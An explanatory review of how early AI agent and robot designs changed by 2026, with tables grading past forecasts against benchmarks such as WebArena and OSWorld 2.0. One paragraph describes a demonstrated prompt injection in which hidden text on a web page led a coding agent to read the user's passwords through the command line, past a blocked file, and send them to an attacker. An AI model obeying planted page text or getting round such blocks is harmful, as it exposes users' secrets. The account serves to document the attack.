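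OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. It combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. It asked the user to confirm important steps, such as placing an order, and to take over when a site required a password. In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator and deep research into ChatGPT agent, which could switch between a visual browser, a text browser like WebGPT's, and a command line.

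By 2026, models also wrote programs to help them browse. Willison reported that Anthropic's February 2026 search tools let Claude run code that filters web pages before they enter its context.

Browsers that act for a user have also made malicious web pages more dangerous. In November 2025, Willison described an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity, in which a web page contained instructions in one-pixel type. A model receives both its task and the pages it reads as text, so it may treat a sentence on a page as an instruction. In this demonstration, the model collected passwords from the user's files and used a browser to send them to the attacker. The wrapper blocked direct access to the file with the passwords, but the model read it through the command line instead. The browser's list of permitted sites included one that anyone could use to collect incoming data.

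### Robots without a list of skills

In SayCan, a language model chose a skill and a separate controller moved the robot. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from July 2023, used one network for both. The researchers started with a model trained on images and text from the web, then trained it further on a mix of web data and recordings of robots in an office kitchen.

RT-2 writes each movement as eight whole numbers. One of them shows whether to stop, six give changes in the gripper's position and rotation, and the last sets how far it opens. Apart from the signal to stop, each number ranges from 0 to 255. The probability of a movement a₁, …, a₈ is therefore a product of next-token predictions:

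p(a₁, …, a₈ | image, instruction) = Π p(a_k | image, instruction, a₁, …, a_{k−1})

The wrapper turns the numbers into motion, takes a new picture and runs the model again, up to a few times a second. There is no separate affordance function to estimate which movements are possible, so the model has to learn this from images and recordings.

RT-2 made it easier to apply knowledge from the web to unfamiliar objects and requests, but its researchers reported that it did not learn new kinds of motion from web data and could only use its physical skills in new ways. As with *Code as Policies*, engineers can't test every movement in advance. RT-2 also lacks the scores that showed why SayCan chose each step.

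Gemini Robotics, released in March 2025, applied the same approach to Google's Gemini 2.0. Alongside it, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER, which reasons about objects and space and can direct a robot's existing controllers by writing code, much as in *Code as Policies*.

Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, still uses a language planner with a separate controller. The planner, called the ER model, searches the web if necessary and passes each step to the action model as a sentence. In one demonstration, it looked up local recycling rules before the robot sorted rubbish. It also estimates how far the task has progressed, which Inner Monologue did with separate detectors. The main difference from SayCan is that the action model accepts instructions in ordinary language rather than entries on a fixed list.

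### Planners after Cicero

Few later systems closely followed Cicero in combining a separate planner with a language model. In 2023, Zelai Xu and colleagues built an agent for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion, in which a language model suggested several actions and a policy trained by reinforcement learning picked one. *Tree of Thoughts*, published the same year by a team that included ReAct's first author, used a search program to direct a language model. The model proposed several next steps and rated how promising they were, and the program selected which to pursue and when to backtrack. Unlike Cicero's planner, the program had no neural networks of its own.

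No widely used language model is known to rely on a separate planner for its decisions, as Cicero did. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's creators, joined OpenAI in 2023 to look for a general version of the methods he had used in games, and later worked on o1, which considers alternatives in the reasoning it writes before answering. This method applies to far more than board games, but it is harder to check. Researchers could inspect the values that Cicero's planner assigned to moves, whereas a model's written reasoning may not show what led to its answer.

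### What happened to each component

"Absorbed" in the table means that training now does the work.

| Component in 2022 | Outcome | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action loop | Kept | A program still runs what the model requests | Willison |
| Thoughts between actions | Absorbed | Reinforcement learning trains reasoning and tool calls together | OpenAI on o3 and o4-mini |
| Worked examples of tool calls | Absorbed | Fine-tuning teaches the model when and how to call tools | Schick and colleagues |
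| Commands parsed from free text | Absorbed | Models learn to write structured calls | OpenAI on function calling |
| Memory outside the model | Kept | The model can search it with tools | Willison |
| Text-only browser | Kept | It now works beside a visual browser | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent |
| Mouse and keyboard control | Kept | The model works from screenshots | Anthropic on computer use |
| Programs written by the model | Kept | Code also filters search results | Willison |
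| SayCan's scored list of skills | Dropped | One network writes the movements | Google DeepMind on RT-2 |
| Separate success detectors | Absorbed | The planning model estimates progress | Google DeepMind on Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
| Language planner above robot skills | Kept | It sends sentences to an action model | Google DeepMind on Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
| Cicero's separate planner | Dropped | The language model chooses the moves itself | Duffy and colleagues |

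## Which expectations of 2021–2022 came true?

Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI, in August 2021, four months before WebGPT appeared. In it, people in 2022 dream of an assistant that responds to "Buy me a USB stick" by searching the web, comparing a few products and ordering one. Programmers try to build such assistants by linking many prompts into what he called "bureaucracies". Most of the resulting apps fail in 2023, some start working in 2024, and in 2026 assistants succeed at serious economic tasks.

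The 2022 systems' developers made narrower forecasts. In August 2022, Ahn and colleagues wrote that a robot's performance could improve "simply by enhancing the underlying language model". In September, Adept predicted that "a few years from now" people would mostly use natural language to interact with computers, and that graphical interfaces would soon seem as archaic as landline phones. In October, Yao and colleagues suggested that combining ReAct with reinforcement learning "could result in stronger agents".

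Others were worried or doubtful. Habryka guessed that WebGPT's main effect would be to draw more people in the same direction. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge expressed doubt that a model like ACT-1 would be reliable. For comparison, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", a passage that If Anyone Builds It quotes.

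The table grades these forecasts by what had happened at the end of 2025, then by the evidence of 2026.

| Forecast | End of 2025 | With the evidence of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: in 2024, agents are easy to build but undependable | Met | No change |
| Kokotajlo: AI plays Diplomacy at expert level in 2025 | Partly met, as it happened in 2022 | No change |
| Kokotajlo: training on games leads to useful assistants | Missed | No change |
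| Kokotajlo: assistants do serious work in 2026 | Not yet due | Partly met |
| Ahn and colleagues: better language models make better robots | Partly met | No change |
| Habryka: WebGPT leads others in the same direction | Partly met | No change |
| Adept: most computer use is in natural language | Missed | Still missed |
| The Algorithmic Bridge: models like ACT-1 are unreliable | Met | Met for long tasks, much less so for short ones |
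| Yao and colleagues: reinforcement learning makes stronger agents | Met | No change |
| Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | Unclear | Unclear |

### Kokotajlo's story

*What 2026 looks like* was most accurate about its early years. Kokotajlo placed the first "prompt programming libraries" in 2022, and LangChain appeared that October. AutoGPT attracted great interest in 2023 but did not work reliably. For 2024, the story describes models that write notes to themselves between steps, get distracted and drift into nonsense. Kokotajlo wrote that building an impressive system would be easy, but that for most tasks nobody could yet "get it to do OK all the time". This fits the web agents of 2024 well. He was too pessimistic about the notes, since o1 showed late that year how much a model could gain from reasoning at length in writing.

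*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions. It counts 7 of 9 as fully correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. In total, 19 were correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 were wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after talking to Eli Lifland, who has written forecasts with Kokotajlo. One of the clearest misses was the sceptical prediction that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 as chatbot growth slowed.

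Kokotajlo also expected an AI to reach expert level at Diplomacy in 2025. Cicero had done so in 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes. His more important expectation was that this kind of training would lead to useful assistants. In the story, developers get them by building a language model into a larger system and training the whole system on Diplomacy, then on more games.

Kokotajlo called this part of his forecast "totally wrong" in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Developers had trained models on mathematics, programming and web research rather than video games. He had also overlooked that processing a game's images takes a lot of computation and that a chatbot that plays games would bring in little extra revenue.

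He told Collier that he had correctly predicted agents in 2025 that could use a computer, browse the web and run for long periods. The essay is vaguer. It predicts that systems will become good at tasks "in a sort of agentic way" in 2025, and that working assistants will arrive in 2026.

The essay's record is impressive, but it is weak evidence that such stories usually come true. People went back to this one partly because it had aged well, and few others wrote anything as detailed in 2021 to compare it with. Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

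### Capability on short tasks

WebArena gives agents tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for software developers. *WebArena* (2023) reports that when the benchmark launched in July 2023, GPT-4 completed 14.4% of the 812 tasks and people completed 78.2%.

Later agents did much better even with models of the same generation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o completed 13.1% of the tasks without a special wrapper and 54.6% with WebOperator, which generates and scores possible actions before choosing one. The comparison table in *WebOperator* (2025) shows a similar pattern for GPT-4, which scored 15.0% in one wrapper and 35.5% in another. A better wrapper could therefore more than double a model's score, and sometimes quadruple it, without further training.

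The human score is an imperfect upper limit. *WebATLAS* (2025) treats it as a sign that many of the tasks are impossible, though people may also have made mistakes. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out another flaw in WebArena. Changes that an agent made during one task remained in place for the next, so a mistake could affect later results.

Researchers responded with several new versions. WebArena-Lite keeps 165 checked tasks. WebArena-Verified keeps the original setting but has audited reference answers and more predictable scoring, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains. WebArena-Pro replaces everything with 300 new tasks on 20 applications, and 79 of the tasks require the agent to use audio or video. The best agents, using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3%. This score can't be compared directly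 with WebOperator's, which was eight points lower, because the tasks were entirely different.

OSWorld covers a whole desktop computer instead of just a browser, and its history is similar. Xie and colleagues introduced it in April 2024 with 369 tasks. People completed 72.4% of them, and the best model completed 12.2%. A revised version, OSWorld-Verified, followed in July 2025 and fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to the news site gentic.news.

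Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 66.3% on the revised version, according to Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, which collects scores from other sources. One of the strongest models at the end of 2025 still failed about a third of these tasks, most of which take a person only a few minutes. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best specialised agent at 90.2%. Both scores are well above the 2024 human score, although that was measured on the original tasks.

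METR's time horizons also rose quickly. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. The series is therefore good evidence of progress through 2025, but it can't precisely measure the strongest models of 2026.

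### What explains the progress?

The forecast in the ReAct paper was easy to meet, since Yao and colleagues wrote only that reinforcement learning "could" help. Developers had exceeded it by the end of 2025, when they were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, search and operate computers. WebOperator's results show that progress also came from other sources.

Yao and colleagues put more weight on a different expectation, that better results would require learning from more high-quality human annotations. This has held up less well, since methods like Search-R1 work without them.

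Ahn and colleagues based their forecast about robots on SayCan's results with FLAN and PaLM. Replacing FLAN with PaLM cut planning failures by about half but execution failures by only a third. PaLM helped most where understanding the request was the obstacle. The robot completed every single-skill instruction with PaLM, compared with two-thirds of them with FLAN. The two models did equally well when the right step depended on the robot's current state, and FLAN completed one more instruction out of 15 when the request used an abstract noun, as in "Bring me a fruit".

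The forecast has only partly been met. Google's later robots use models built on Gemini, which broadly fits the forecast, but they also have new skills and new training data, so it's unclear from their results how much the language model contributed. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to keep a robot's skills fixed and change only the language model, as Ahn and colleagues did.

Habryka was right about the direction of research. OpenAI named WebGPT as an inspiration for its browsing plugin, and other groups have trained web agents with reinforcement learning. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) cites two such projects, WebRL and WebAgent-R1. But WebArena's sites are copies that researchers run themselves, so an agent training on them can't cause the permanent side effects on the live web that worried Habryka most.

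It is less clear that WebGPT caused this work, since Shameem had tried a similar idea, and Kokotajlo had described one, before OpenAI published anything about WebGPT.

### Reliability on long tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the laboratory that built the original benchmark, shows that agents could not do most office work by the middle of 2026, despite their high scores on OSWorld-Verified. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the old ones.

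In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim. It has a PDF guide to follow, and it needs to find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank records, and take the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting the form.

Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and there are two ways to add up the results. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the definitions. If s_i is the agent's score on task i, from 0 to 1, then over N tasks

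partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full completion rate of 0%.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the paper, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Its average score on the tasks it did not complete was therefore about 43%. A partly correct expenses claim may be of little use, because someone has to find out which parts are wrong.

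The failures were also spread unevenly. If every checkpoint had the same independent 54.8% chance of success, the agent would almost never pass all 27. But it completed a fifth of the tasks, so it must have done some tasks very well and others badly. METR saw the same pattern in its repeated runs.

Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, or any that take longer. METR's time horizons for models of the same period are measured in hours, at a 50% success rate. The difference suggests that a time horizon measured mostly on technical tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work reliably in office software.

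According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents rarely had trouble clicking or writing code. They forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes or repairing them. In one case, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

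The models also guessed when they should have asked the user. In 2022, Adept expected ACT-1 to become more helpful "by asking for clarifications about what we want". Six tasks in OSWorld 2.0 test whether models do this. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% on these tasks and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, so the strongest models of early 2026 had only partly learned to ask.

Scores rose again within months, but companies often reported the more flattering measure. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Steel, a company that collects such results, lists this on its leaderboard as a partial score on the 82 of the 108 tasks that are offline. The closest comparison is therefore with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, although the sets of tasks differ. Anthropic reported both measures for Claude Fable 5.1, but it had changed some of the tasks and the grading.

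| Benchmark | Agent | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

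The Algorithmic Bridge's doubt is therefore out of date for short tasks like those in ACT-1's videos, but still justified for work that takes an hour or more. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026 has also partly come true. Assistants can now do many of the things people imagined in 2021, including shopping online, but they can't yet do a long office task reliably.

### Adoption and Adept's fate

Adept's main forecast, about what people would do, was its least accurate. More than three years later, at the end of 2025, graphical interfaces had not become archaic, and people still used most software by clicking, tapping and typing into boxes. Agents had also learned to operate these interfaces, which gives companies less reason to replace them. The applications in WebArena-Pro, which Kerboua and colleagues modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb, all have ordinary graphical interfaces.

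Two of Adept's smaller predictions were more accurate. It expected that manuals would be for models instead of people, and that beginners could use complex software without training. In 22 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the agent has to follow a tutorial, so the user doesn't need to read it. However, beginners may still miss the agent's mistakes.

Adept also expected delays to be barely noticeable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is faster than a person, but slow enough that the user would do something else while waiting.

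Adept correctly expected models to operate ordinary software, but it did not remain a leading developer of agents. Models that could do this came mainly from companies that could afford to train the largest general models and then teach them to use a computer. Adept said that its original plan, to build both its own large models and a product for businesses, would have required raising much more money. In June 2024, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with several other founders and employees, and licensed some of its technology.

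Altman's forecast has two parts. In 2025, companies were selling agents that could do some office tasks, including OpenAI's Operator. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how Microsoft, Google and xAI also promoted agents heavily that year. These announcements show what companies were offering, but they are little evidence of how much work customers handed over to the agents.

The number of users doesn't settle the question either. Kokotajlo told Collier that billions of people now talk to chatbots, far more than the hundreds of millions he had predicted for 2026. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice is using it as a tool and still does the work themselves. Kokotajlo also called 2026, not 2025, the year of the AI assistant.

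Cost may partly explain why businesses waited. In the June 2026 tests, one attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 task with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72. The model fully completed about one task in five, so each completed task cost roughly $350, not counting the cost of checking which attempts had succeeded. The figure for GPT-5.5 was nearly $200. Many employers could pay a person less for 1.6 hours of work.

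These settings were expensive, but prices soon fell. According to Steel, Simular, which helped create the benchmark, later reported fully completing 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. If that figure is accurate, some of this work could have become worth delegating during 2026 when it had not been a few months earlier.

The second part of Altman's forecast was about what companies produce, which neither costs nor benchmark scores measure. An agent could save an employee several hours without changing the company's output, if the employee spends those hours checking its work. Judging the forecast would require comparing what similar companies produce with and without agents. Altman wrote only that the change "may" happen, so even a clear negative result for 2025 would not strictly have proved him wrong.
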